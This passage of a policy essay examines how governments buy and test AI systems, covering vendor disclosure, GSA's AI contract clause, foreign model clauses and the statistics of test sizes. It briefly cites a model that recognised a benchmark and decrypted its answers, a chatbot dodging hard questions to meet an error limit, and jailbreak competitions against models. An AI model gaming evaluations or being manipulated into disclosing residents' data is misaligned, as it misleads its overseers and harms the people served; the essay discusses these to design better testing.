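A careful vendor may also have a reason to withhold its test results. If it reports 79.5 per cent accuracy in a public register and its rival claims only "high accuracy", a buyer who can't check either statement may prefer the rival. This is close to Akerlof's used-car market, in which sellers gain nothing from honesty unless buyers can recognise it. If so, better questions on the form will not help much until buyers can test the answers. A government could also make it safer for vendors to answer by accepting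 test results in confidence, as far as its public-records law allows, though other governments would then learn nothing from them.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that governments should keep using the FactSheet because, although it works badly as an evaluation, it works well as a way to start a conversation with vendors. An official who reads that a vendor manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" can ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. When one vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", a city could reply with its own use case and ask again. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to hold the answer against it, and the two then worked on the system together. Vendors saw a benefit too, and one said that being open had brought it more opportunities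 with state and local governments.

This is plausible, since vendors describe the intended use of their products fairly well on the form. But the evidence comes from people who chose to take part in the coalition, and the researchers volunteered there and worked with its leaders. Nobody has compared purchases that began with a FactSheet with similar purchases that did not.

The argument also assumes that the official will notice when an answer is empty. Jennifer's department asked good questions but could not tell whether the replies were acceptable. A less experienced office might read "high accuracy" and ask nothing further. A friendly relationship with a vendor is also a risk, because vendor capture can begin in early talks. An office could reduce both problems by agreeing on follow-up questions with its caseworkers before it speaks to any vendor. Kuehnert and colleagues accept that conversation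 is not enough. They advise the coalition not to certify products on FactSheets alone, and they recommend adding independent audits, pilots or tests.

### When a vendor refuses

Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors refusing reasonable requests than of vendors helping. Some vendors called information about their models proprietary, would not give accuracy figures for different groups of residents, or would not say whether they would train their models on a city's data. One of the helpful vendors, a maker of autonomous drones, told a city about the limits of its technology, and the city changed its rules to avoid flying the drones where they were inaccurate.

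Whether a vendor's refusal to answer had consequences depended largely on the reviewer's authority within the city. Rebecca, a data and analytics chief in a medium-sized city, worked under a council policy that required an AI review before any purchase. When a vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, she rejected the product. Reviewers in other cities reached similar conclusions about a vendor but could not stop the purchase. Another council can adopt the same policy without hiring an engineer, so this may be one of the cheaper improvements available to a small government. The reviewer must still be able to recognise a bad answer, although this is easy when the vendor flatly refuses to give one.

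Officials more readily refused a product because of its price. Four of the 19 employees mentioned deciding against an AI system because it cost too much. The Army also decided against a targeting system when vendors proposed licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, since price is the part of the offer that every buyer can measure.

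Refusing is harder once a contract is in force. Vendors withheld data they had collected on residents, or would not let cities opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because officials were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker, but few cities could give up their email or document software so easily. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Three employees came to regret how they had negotiated a contract only after the system had begun to cause harm.

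Vendors also didn't usually test their systems once the systems were in use. Hana, an IT analyst, worked in a department that wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked. The vendor provided no evaluation and no advice on how to do one, so she and her colleagues devised their own measures. Four of the 19 employees said they had evaluated systems themselves, and seven thought monitoring was the vendor's job.

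All four employees who did their own evaluations worked in cities of more than 500,000 people. This might be chance, since more than half of all interviewees worked in cities that size, but it would also make sense if testing takes staff that small cities lack. Leaving evaluation to the vendor is understandable in a small office, but it isn't verification, because the vendor controls the evidence. Johnson and colleagues also point out that companies have little reason to report bad results about their own products.

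### What large buyers learned by repetition

Federal agencies have larger budgets and more staff than any city in these studies, yet they made mistakes that a county might make. FEMA bought a generative AI tool to help write plans for reducing damage from floods and other disasters, using an existing contract that ruled out further testing by the vendor. It could not have met its deadlines with a new contract. In February 2026, Homeland Security officials told GAO that FEMA no longer used the tool, but GAO does not say that the missing tests were the reason.

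Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, had bought the tool through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated with vendors. A department that buys this way can start sooner but gives up the right to ask for tests, as does a city that uses its neighbour's contract. That loss is easy to overlook because it has no effect on the day of signing.

Buyers can improve, as the Pentagon did with Maven, a military system it first funded without clear requirements. The early contracts were too vague for officials to enforce the weekly software deliveries they needed, so they wrote more detailed requirements into later ones.

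Maven officials also awarded small contracts to several vendors and tried the products before committing to a larger purchase. They formed teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and security experts. Lawyers and programme staff met for two days to work out what data rights the government needed, though officials said afterwards that they still needed more training on data rights. GAO bases its report of these changes on officials' accounts and does not say whether Maven now makes fewer mistakes. But the changes clearly move the programme from weak specification towards better specification and testing.

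A county would struggle to follow Maven's path. Contracts in the dataset Kim and Kesari used lasted seven years on average. At that length, a county would sign its third contract fourteen years after its first, when the staff who remembered the first would probably have left. It is also unlikely to pay several vendors for trial contracts. It could more affordably start with a short licence, treat the first year as a trial, and keep a set of test questions from it for the next purchase.

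An agency can buy AI often and still fail to learn from it. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for a system to detect signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers. In January 2023, it dropped the system before full use because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. That was probably a good decision, and it required comparing the tools. But officials recorded no lessons from it, although the department was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.

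FEMA staff had a similar experience with a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial photographs. They noticed that it struggled to tell different kinds of homes apart, and expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not write this down. FEMA then kept the vendor on for another twelve months, and other staff could have relied on the system without hearing about the problem. This system has also since gone out of use. The case also shows that an office's own staff can find faults in ordinary use, at least when they can compare the output with a photograph, which they could not do with a chatbot that wrongly turns people away.

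None of the four agencies that GAO examined in depth required officials to record what they had learned from buying AI. Officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy it on their own. There were exceptions. GSA, for example, reused contract terms from earlier purchases and repeatedly tested the models on USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to collect lessons systematically. A government can therefore buy a lot of AI while each of its offices remains inexperienced. The number of earlier purchases is a poor measure of competence unless the same people made them or somebody kept notes.

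### What reaches the contracts

Contracts show what officials obtained, which can differ from what they told interviewers they meant to ask for. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77 per cent as boilerplate, such as clauses on events beyond the parties' control. Another 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency (including rights to audit), 3.0 per cent with cybersecurity, and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability (including tests for bias).

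The percentages overstate the problem, because any contract needs a lot of boilerplate and a single good testing clause can be enough. The number of clauses per contract is a more useful measure. The figures imply about 200 transparency provisions, slightly less than one per contract, and about 90 on fairness and accountability, or two for every five contracts. Some contracts may contain several, which would leave more contracts with none than these averages suggest. The count also doesn't measure how demanding the clauses are, so a vague promise of fairness counts as much as a test with a pass mark.

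Kim and Kesari's main example of harm is MiDAS, a fraud-detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency bought in 2013. Over two years it wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and 93 per cent of its accusations were false. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provision for independent checks of the system's performance. Unlike Maven's officials, Michigan had already been through a failure when it signed its next contract, a ten-year deal worth about $78 million to replace MiDAS, but that contract has no such provision either.

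Kim and Kesari argue that audit clauses could have exposed the error rate before it did so much damage. The clauses could have done so if the agency had used them, but even an office without data scientists could have found this flaw. Experienced caseworkers checking a random sample of 100 accusations by hand would have found that about 93 were wrong.

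## What AI contract clauses let a buyer check and enforce

Michigan's unemployment agency twice signed contracts that gave it no meaningful right to an independent check. An agency that wants such a right can now start from the standard AI terms published by the United States, European public buyers, Australia and Chile. These terms show what a buyer could check and enforce if it used all its rights, but not how often buyers use them.

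The most detailed evidence is a US federal clause, 552.239-7001, which GSA made compulsory in its new language model contracts from 19 October 2026. Vendors argued over the wording for much of the year, so the final text is a rough guide to what large AI companies will accept from a powerful customer.

### What the federal clause covers

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers products such as chatbots, generative assistants and document tools in which a language model is a "material feature", provided that government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause does not apply if only the vendor uses the model, for its internal work, or if the product contains a model that the government neither needs nor uses.

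It also covers only language models, so face matching, gunshot detection and fraud detectors like MiDAS would normally fall outside it. The March 2026 draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" in general. The narrower scope leaves out many of the systems that have done the most documented harm to residents.

Where the clause does apply, it overrides any conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. This matters a lot to a buyer because a vendor's standard terms may forbid automated testing or let the vendor change the model without notice.

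GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules ahead of planned formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a contracting officer may add such changes to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the vendor something in return. A county that realises in the second year of a contract that it needs a right to test would also have to bargain for it.

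### A weak promise and a strong right to test

The accuracy clause quoted in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires the vendor only to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The clause doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify questions on which to measure errors.

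This is close to the second of the county's four wordings, so a bad test result would not by itself prove a breach. A federal agency that found 7 per cent of a chatbot's answers materially wrong would still have to show that the vendor had made too little effort.

The government's right to test is much stronger. The government may run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and any other factor it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post explaining the clause to private buyers, points out that these tests apply to the system as deployed and configured for its users. A vendor therefore can't satisfy the clause by offering a separate demonstration version. If the county's chatbot searches a library of benefit rules before answering, a test of the underlying model alone would miss any errors in that library.

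The March draft also let the government keep its test questions and methods secret but share the results so that the vendor could fix faults. This suits an office that plans to test repeatedly, because it can tell the vendor that the chatbot fails on housing grants without revealing the questions.

An agency that dislikes the results can stop using the model "at any time" without proving a breach, so even a simple test can have a quick effect. But suspension helps only a buyer that can manage without the system. If the county has moved its caseworkers to other jobs, the vendor knows that switching off the chatbot would leave residents without answers.

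Financial liability is a weaker threat. If the government ends an order because of the vendor's failure, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs, such as removing the system and moving the data, is capped at 25 per cent of that order's value, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. That alone would not deter the vendor in the earlier example, which saves $200,000 by skipping safety work, even if the buyer were certain to catch it and collect. The vendor's total loss could be larger, because the cap applies only to decommissioning costs and the vendor would also lose the remaining payments and perhaps some later business.

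In practice, a buyer can hold a vendor to the clause mainly because it can test the system and leave. This works well for GSA, which already offers agencies several competing models on one platform, but much less well for a county locked in to one vendor.

### When the model changes

A chatbot that passes its test in January may be running on a different model by June. The clause requires the vendor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or makes answers less accurate. The vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and what harm it found.

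The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, as Zava notes, so residents may already have received bad advice by then. A vendor that never tests for a fault may never identify it, and so never owe a notice. The duty therefore works best with a vendor that is already careful, and it gives a careless one a small extra reason not to look for faults, unless that vendor expects the buyer to find them first. The notice is a useful addition to the county's own repeated test but a poor replacement for it.

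When a vendor plans to replace or withdraw a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one while the old one is still running. The trial must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava recommends running both models on the same cases during the trial and comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, speed and cost. For the county, this comparison is simpler than judging the new model on its own, because staff only have to check whether it does worse than the one they have already accepted.

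The vendor often does not control the timing. If another company built the model and is retiring it, the vendor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement when it becomes available. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that took the full five business days would tell its customers on 7 October, leaving 54 days. If the vendor then needs a month to adapt its chatbot to the new model, the county has about three and a half weeks to test it, less than the clause's normal minimum of 30 days for a major version.

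A vendor can also shut down its testing tools. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on the same November day, so a buyer that relied on it would have had to rebuild its test just when it needed to run it. A county that keeps its questions and answer key in an ordinary spreadsheet avoids this problem.

For systems that work in several steps, the vendor must also supply a summary of what the system did, including which sources it retrieved and which model handled the request. The requirement covers only steps that the system performs and records, and the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary can still help a caseworker find out why a chatbot gave the wrong income limit. If it shows that the chatbot retrieved last year's rules, that is probably the cause of the error.

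### How the wording changed

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GSA circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026 and another in March. The March draft followed what the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose and barred those systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies.

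Such a ban can work against safety terms. A county would want its chatbot to refuse to help someone forge proof of income, and the chatbot may refuse because of the vendor's policies. A buyer that copied the March wording could unknowingly give up a protection that the vendor provided by default.

GSA extended the first comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). It published a revised draft in June and received more than 75 comments over the summer. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection of vendors' intellectual property, but asked GSA to clarify the scope, narrow the government's ownership of data, phase in the rules and relax duties that developers of openly available models could not meet. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully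 calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, and that Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

Some of the resulting changes weakened the buyer's position. Under the March version, the vendor "must provide" tools for running the government's tests automatically, but under the final clause it must only make best efforts to do so. A vendor can now argue that its system has no suitable connection for automated testing and that building one would be unreasonable. A large agency might build its own, but a small office would have to type its test questions in by hand.

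The June draft also excused vendors from documenting trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Some cities' vendors already call basic performance figures proprietary, so this exception could let vendors withhold the information a buyer needs. Even the March draft required only "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never tested its product for accuracy would not have had to produce any results.

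The June draft also capped the vendor's decommissioning costs, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The notice requirement is reasonable because an inexpert buyer's test may be wrong. The cap mainly helps the vendor. The March draft had no cap, but it made vendors pay these costs only if they broke its "unbiased AI principles", which covered truthfulness and political neutrality.

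Other changes made the vendor's duties clearer. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The main vendor must make best efforts to vet them and remains responsible for carrying out the clause. The buyer can therefore hold one company to account, although that company could defend itself by showing that it chose its subcontractors carefully.

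GSA also removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, who said the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said could mean very different things to different people. Because the term is undefined, officials have a lot of discretion in applying the test, and vendors can't tell from it how to pass.

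Two changes favoured the buyer. The June draft let the government suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and the final clause removes that condition. The final clause also expressly covers document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft, according to the law firm PilieroMazza, did not cover AI embedded in common commercial products. This partly closes a gap that let AI reach offices without a specification.

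The comments made little difference to the accuracy terms. The March draft used "commercial efforts" and the final clause uses "reasonable efforts", so GSA never proposed requiring the vendor to achieve a specific result. The right to test remained after both rounds, and only the tools for it were weakened. This suggests vendors can accept testing by customers, though they may accept terms from the federal government that they would refuse from a county.

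### Other governments' texts

The White House budget office's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, comes closer to a full testing routine than GSA's clause does, because it covers testing before the contract is awarded, regular evaluation afterwards and test data kept from the vendor.

But the memorandum is an instruction to federal agencies, so its requirements bind a vendor only when a contracting officer writes them into a contract. An agency that reuses an old contract, as FEMA did, may be unable to add them.

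The European model clauses come from a public buyers' network that the European Commission supports. The March 2025 edition has a full version for systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for others. A system that decides who receives a benefit would be high-risk, while a chatbot that only explains the rules might not be. Both versions are voluntary. The full version follows the Act closely, with terms on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and audits.

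The European clauses have the buyer and vendor write the required level of accuracy, and how to measure it, in an annex, which GSA's accuracy term does not. An expert buyer can use the annex to set a precise duty. An inexperienced one may leave it vague or let the vendor fill it in, and end up with a long contract but no usable accuracy requirement. The clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a county that attached them to a vendor's standard agreement could gain a right to audit and still have to pay for a chatbot that failed.

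Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers a set of clauses for buyers to choose from, with separate terms for buying an AI system and for hiring a firm that uses AI to do other work. The terms for hiring a firm require it to be open about its use of AI and keep it responsible for the quality of its work. GSA's clause normally excludes a contractor's internal use of AI, so the Australian terms are more useful to a city that hires a consultant to summarise residents' comments. Copying them requires no technical knowledge.

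The table compares the main safety terms. "Main contract" means that the consequence depends on the rest of the agreement.

| Term | Vendor's promise | Measure | Test data | Tester | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA: accuracy | Reasonable efforts | No pass mark | None specified | None specified | Possible termination, if the government can prove too little effort |
| GSA: automated assessments | Best efforts to provide test tools | The government's own benchmarks | Government's | Government | Suspension at any time, but no set penalty for a bad score |
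| GSA: harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying one | Whether the change is "material" | Vendor's | Vendor | Possible termination, if the government learns of the change |
| GSA: replacement models | Reasonable efforts to allow a 30-day or 15-day trial | Days of access | Buyer's own cases | Government | Possible termination, though a third party may control the date |
| M-25-22: evaluation | Whatever the agency writes into the contract | Repeated evaluation, for instance every quarter | Agency's, kept from the vendor | Agency or an independent evaluator | Main contract |
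| EU clauses: accuracy | The level stated in an annex | The method stated in the annex | For the parties to agree | Vendor, with audits by the buyer | Main contract |
| Australian clauses: AI used in a service | Openness and responsibility for the work | Whether the vendor disclosed its use | None needed | Buyer, from the vendor's records | Main contract |

None of these terms combines a pass mark, the buyer's own questions and an automatic consequence, as the county's fourth wording did. This is partly unavoidable, because a model clause has to suit thousands of purchases, and a 2 per cent limit that is sensible for a benefits chatbot would be meaningless for a tool that drafts press releases. A buyer who copies a model clause therefore still has to supply the pass mark and the questions, which are the parts that vary most and that inexperienced offices find hardest.

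### Checklists or results

Governments disagree about how to fill that gap. One approach is a technical checklist that covers how the vendor built, documented and tested its system. The other is an outcome-based contract, in which the buyer pays for a measured result regardless of how the vendor achieves it.

Supporters of checklists can point to harms that don't appear in results until it is too late. A chatbot may answer every question correctly while its vendor stores residents' enquiries without proper security. A buyer can also use a checklist before there is a product to test, and it can alert the vendor to problems it had not considered. But somebody has to judge the answers, which the city privacy specialist who asked for R-squared values found difficult.

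An outcome-based contract appeals to inexperienced buyers because a county doesn't need to understand language models to see that a resident received the wrong answer. It also leaves the vendor free to change its methods. But a vendor will concentrate on whatever the contract measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, so the contract must define the result well enough that the vendor can't meet the definition without doing what the buyer intended.

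Consider how the two would deal with four faults in the benefits chatbot.

1. The chatbot applies the state's income limit to a county housing grant and turns away people who qualify. A checklist will probably miss this, because the vendor can truthfully report that it has documented its data and tested the system. A test on the county's own cases will find it, provided that some of them concern the grant.
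2. The vendor uses residents' questions to train a product for other customers. The chatbot's answers are unaffected, so an outcome test shows nothing. A direct question about data use and a matching prohibition are better, although the county will still depend on the vendor's honesty or on an audit.
3. A stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing another resident's case. Ordinary benefit questions won't expose this weakness. A checklist might ask whether the vendor has tested for it, but a county without an expert could not tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Either approach needs outside skill here.
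4. The chatbot avoids difficult questions. Suppose it gets 6 answers in every 100 wrong, and 5 of those errors fall among the 20 hardest questions. If the vendor makes it refer those 20 to a caseworker, it answers 80 questions and gets 1 wrong, an error rate of 1.25 per cent. It now meets a 2 per cent limit, although one resident in five gets no answer from it.

Outcome-based contracts can still work in the last case, because the county can limit referrals as well as errors. A referral may also be the right response to a hard question, and is certainly better than a wrong answer. But the case shows that the county has to choose its measures carefully, so it is too simple to say that such contracts need "only" measurable results. They require a caseworker's knowledge instead of an engineer's, which is a great advantage for accuracy because the county already employs caseworkers. They do not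 help with security, because nobody at the county knows what a bad result would look like.

The vendor also has to be able to control the result it is paid for. If the county paid according to how many more residents claimed their benefits, the vendor could earn a bonus because a factory closed or lose one because wages rose. Paying for correct answers on a test is less ambitious, but the county can judge the vendor fairly on them.

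The better contract for the chatbot would both measure accuracy by results and use a short checklist for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the vendor trains on residents' data. Questions whose answers the county cannot interpret do little but create work for honest vendors, unless an intermediary reads the replies.

### What a small buyer can copy

Zava recommends that private companies borrow the structure of GSA's clause "without assuming GSA's bargaining power". The same advice suits a county, which needs little bargaining power or skill to use some terms.

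Notice of changes is the easiest clause, because a careful vendor can give it with almost no effort. The March draft has a stronger version than the seven-day notice, requiring 30 days' warning before the vendor adds or materially changes an outside supplier of AI. A county could ask for the same warning before any planned change of model. It should also adopt the trial period for replacements, and could ask for a copy of the notice the vendor receives from the model's developer so that it can check the dates.

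The right to test is nearly as easy to copy. A county can ask a few hundred questions by hand, without automated tools, but it needs the vendor to agree to allow such testing and accept the results. It should also require the vendor to meet a stated error rate on those questions, which GSA's clause does not. GSA can do without this requirement because it can move its agencies to another model. A small office that can't switch needs it in order to demand a better chatbot if the one it bought turns out to be bad.

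A buyer can also easily require a vendor to delete data at the end of the contract, but it is hard to verify that the vendor has done so. The final federal clause requires the vendor to document in writing that it has deleted government data, including copies and models trained on it. Zava suggests agreeing on the form of this record before signing, since a vendor might otherwise list only the files that the customer uploaded. The county must still trust the vendor, but it can act more easily on a false written statement than on the lack of one.

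Whether a buyer can get other terms depends on how much it spends. A vendor selling $20 subscriptions will not let a county's wording override its standard terms, and an office spending $400,000 has only a moderate chance of persuading it to do so. The county has even less influence over the developer of the underlying model, since several contracts may separate them. Asking for unlimited liability could drive away small vendors that would do good work.

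A right to suspend the service "at any time" falls in between. Vendors may resist it because they lose income while the service is off. The county could offer to keep paying for the first two weeks of a suspension, which would reduce the vendor's loss and let the county act quickly on a bad test. The county would need a plan for answering residents during the suspension.

Testing for bias, resistance to misuse and "other factors" depends more on having a laboratory than on bargaining power, so a county could copy the right to run these tests word for word and never be able to use it. If the county has to give something up in negotiations, this right is a better candidate than the right to test accuracy, unless an outside body has agreed to run the tests.

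A county may be able to get some of GSA's bargaining power by buying through GSA. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology from the agency's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA planned to add the clause to those contracts in November 2026. The March draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, which would include these buyers, but a county should confirm that the rights apply to its own order. The draft also let the parties to an order revise several paragraphs by agreement, including the one on notice of changes, so an inexperienced buyer could have agreed to give up a protection that GSA had already obtained.

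## What testing can establish, and what it asks of a small buyer

A county that has won the right to test its benefits chatbot still needs a test whose result the vendor can't easily dispute. Caseworkers can do most of the work of testing accuracy. The amount of work depends on how low an error rate the county wants to show and how accurate the chatbot is.

### Building the test

The county collects real enquiries, such as last year's emails and notes of phone calls, because questions that staff invent tend to be tidier than the ones residents ask. It then removes personal details and draws test cases at random. Local cases also matter because a system that works elsewhere may fail in the county. In *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, Royall (2025) looks back on nearly 30 technology pilots in San Antonio, where classification systems that vendors had trained on closed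 campuses in the Midwest often failed.

A random sample shows how often the chatbot errs across all enquiries, but reveals little about uncommon ones. If housing grants make up 3 per cent of enquiries, a sample of 150 will contain about four or five of them. If the chatbot got a third of its housing answers wrong, those errors would add only one percentage point to its overall error rate. A county that worries about housing grants has to test those enquiries separately.

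Two caseworkers then write the correct answer to each question from the published rules. They work separately and settle their differences before they see the chatbot's answers. Mistakes in this answer key can change the result. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, has 137 questions and a pass mark of 95 per cent. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 127 right. With so few questions, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96 per cent, so the result is undecided. If the key were wrong on two of the 127 questions marked correct, the model would fail. The key to an earlier version of the test had a wrong answer on rheumatic fever.

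The county must keep the questions and answers from the vendor and off the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a well-known test of web searching and decrypted the answers. The county's questions are less well known, but the vendor usually holds the chatbot's logs and can read every question after the first run. The county can write more questions than it needs, use a random selection each time and retire the ones it has used. It can also enter them over several days among ordinary enquiries, so that the vendor cannot easily pick them out.

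Graders should not know which product or version gave an answer. Mixing in some answers by caseworkers makes this harder to guess, and also shows the county how often its own staff are wrong, which helps it choose a reasonable limit. The county must fix the limit before it sees any results. *AusClinBench* raised its pass mark from 90 to 95 per cent after some results were in, and acknowledges that this made it easier for models to fail.

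The county repeats the test whenever the model changes. Even a modest number of questions is informative if the old and new versions answer the same ones. Suppose the new version corrects 3 of the old one's errors but makes 12 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so the county has good reason to object to the update.

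### How many questions it takes

If the chatbot errs with probability p, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that it answers n questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot with a high error rate will seldom do that by luck. After n answers with no errors, the county can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact formula to safety tests and finds that a model that gave no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still answer up to 0.57 per cent of prompts harmfully.

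To show an error rate of at most 2 per cent, the county must ask 149 questions and find no errors. To show this separately for speakers of five languages, it must ask 745. It can save some effort by translating the same 149 questions into each language, as long as it judges the answers in each language separately and residents in all five ask about similar things.

But a test of 149 questions with no errors allowed often fails chatbots that meet the limit. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 per cent, half the limit, passes only about 22 per cent of the time, and its chance of passing in all five languages is about one in 1,800. A fairer test has more questions and allows some errors. The three tests below are equally strict on a chatbot exactly at the limit, but a better chatbot's chance of passing varies greatly between them.

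| Test | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 questions, no errors | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 390 questions, up to 3 errors | 87% | 45% | 5% |
| 970 questions, up to 12 errors | over 99% | 82% | 5% |

The choice of test matters more when the county tests every quarter and may end the contract after two failures, as in the strictest of the four wordings it considered. With 149 questions, a vendor whose chatbot errs once in a hundred answers would have a 96 per cent chance of failing at least two of the year's four tests, which would drive away careful vendors. With 970 questions, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

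*KinyaMed* (2026) reports similarly heavy testing requirements for a system that separates critical cases from routine ones, and they grow as the system's error rate gets closer to the limit. Showing that the system misclassifies fewer than 1 per cent of critical cases as routine takes 368 cases if it makes no errors. For at least an 80 per cent chance of showing this, the test needs 720 cases if the true error rate is 0.2 per cent and 2,470 if it is 0.5 per cent.

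Suppose a caseworker needs 15 minutes to write a question and its answer, and two graders need five minutes each to mark the chatbot's reply. The test with 149 questions then takes about 62 hours of staff time, the one with 390 takes about 160, and the one with 970 takes about 400, or ten weeks for one person. A small county can probably manage the 390-question test at most, and should tell bidders that a chatbot needs an error rate well below 2 per cent to be reasonably sure of passing it.

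The middle test is also inconclusive over a wide range of results. With up to 3 errors in 390, the county can be confident that the chatbot is within the limit, and with 14 or more it can be equally confident that the chatbot is over it. With 4 to 13 errors it can't be confident of either, so the contract has to specify which party an inconclusive result counts against. Before acceptance, it is reasonable to count it against the vendor, which has not yet delivered what it promised. After acceptance, when the county might cancel a service that residents use, an inconclusive result could trigger a second, larger test instead.

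These numbers are for certifying a good chatbot. Catching a bad one takes much less testing. If a chatbot is wrong one time in fifteen, 45 random questions have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one error. Four errors in 50 questions would be strong evidence against a vendor that had promised an error rate of no more than 2 per cent, because a chatbot that met that limit would make four or more errors less than 2 per cent of the time. A county should therefore run a test even if it can spare only one caseworker for two days.

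### What can make the count misleading

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If staff reword 40 real enquiries until they have 745 questions, all the versions of an enquiry will pass or fail together, depending on whether the chatbot understands the rule involved. For the county, 745 clean answers would then support a limit of about 7 per cent, rather than the 0.4 per cent the formula appears to give. *KinyaMed* generated its cases from a small stock of phrases, and warns that its effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases. Similarly, asking the same question ten times shows whether the chatbot answers it consistently, but adds almost nothing about other questions.

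The result also applies only to the kind of question the county asked. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases for a system that turns ordinary language into formal engineering models. That puts the failure rate below about 0.5 per cent, but only for the mixture of prompts and models in the test. Similarly, a county that tests a system on last year's enquiries will not find out how well it answers questions about a benefit that starts this year.

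Grading errors matter more as the limit gets lower. If graders wrongly mark 1 per cent of correct answers as errors, even a perfect chatbot will fail the 149-question test 78 per cent of the time. The county should therefore have a second person check every answer the graders fail. That person should also check a sample of passes, since correcting only the failures would favour the vendor.

### What caseworkers can test, and where they need specialists

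Caseworkers can test for any failure they would recognise when reading an answer. These failures include wrong eligibility advice, invented benefits, outdated income limits, jargon, and not referring hard cases to a person. Staff or volunteers who speak the relevant languages can also check translations.

A deliberate attack is different, because the attacker looks for one question that works and can then reuse it. A random sample of ordinary enquiries doesn't show how hard that question is to find. The AI safety company Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in one that ended on 27 November 2026 and sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8 per cent of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 of the participants had any success. So a county learns very little if an employee spends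 an afternoon trying to extract another resident's file and fails, although a single success would be enough reason to refuse the product.

Severe but rare failures are hard to test for because detecting them takes so many trials. Suppose the county wants to be sure that the chatbot discloses the address of someone hiding from a violent partner in no more than one enquiry in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 test answers with no such disclosure, and a single grader would spend 2,500 hours checking them at five minutes each. Public test sets are too small for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A model that gave one harmful answer in every thousand would have a 73 per cent chance of completing StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, without giving any.

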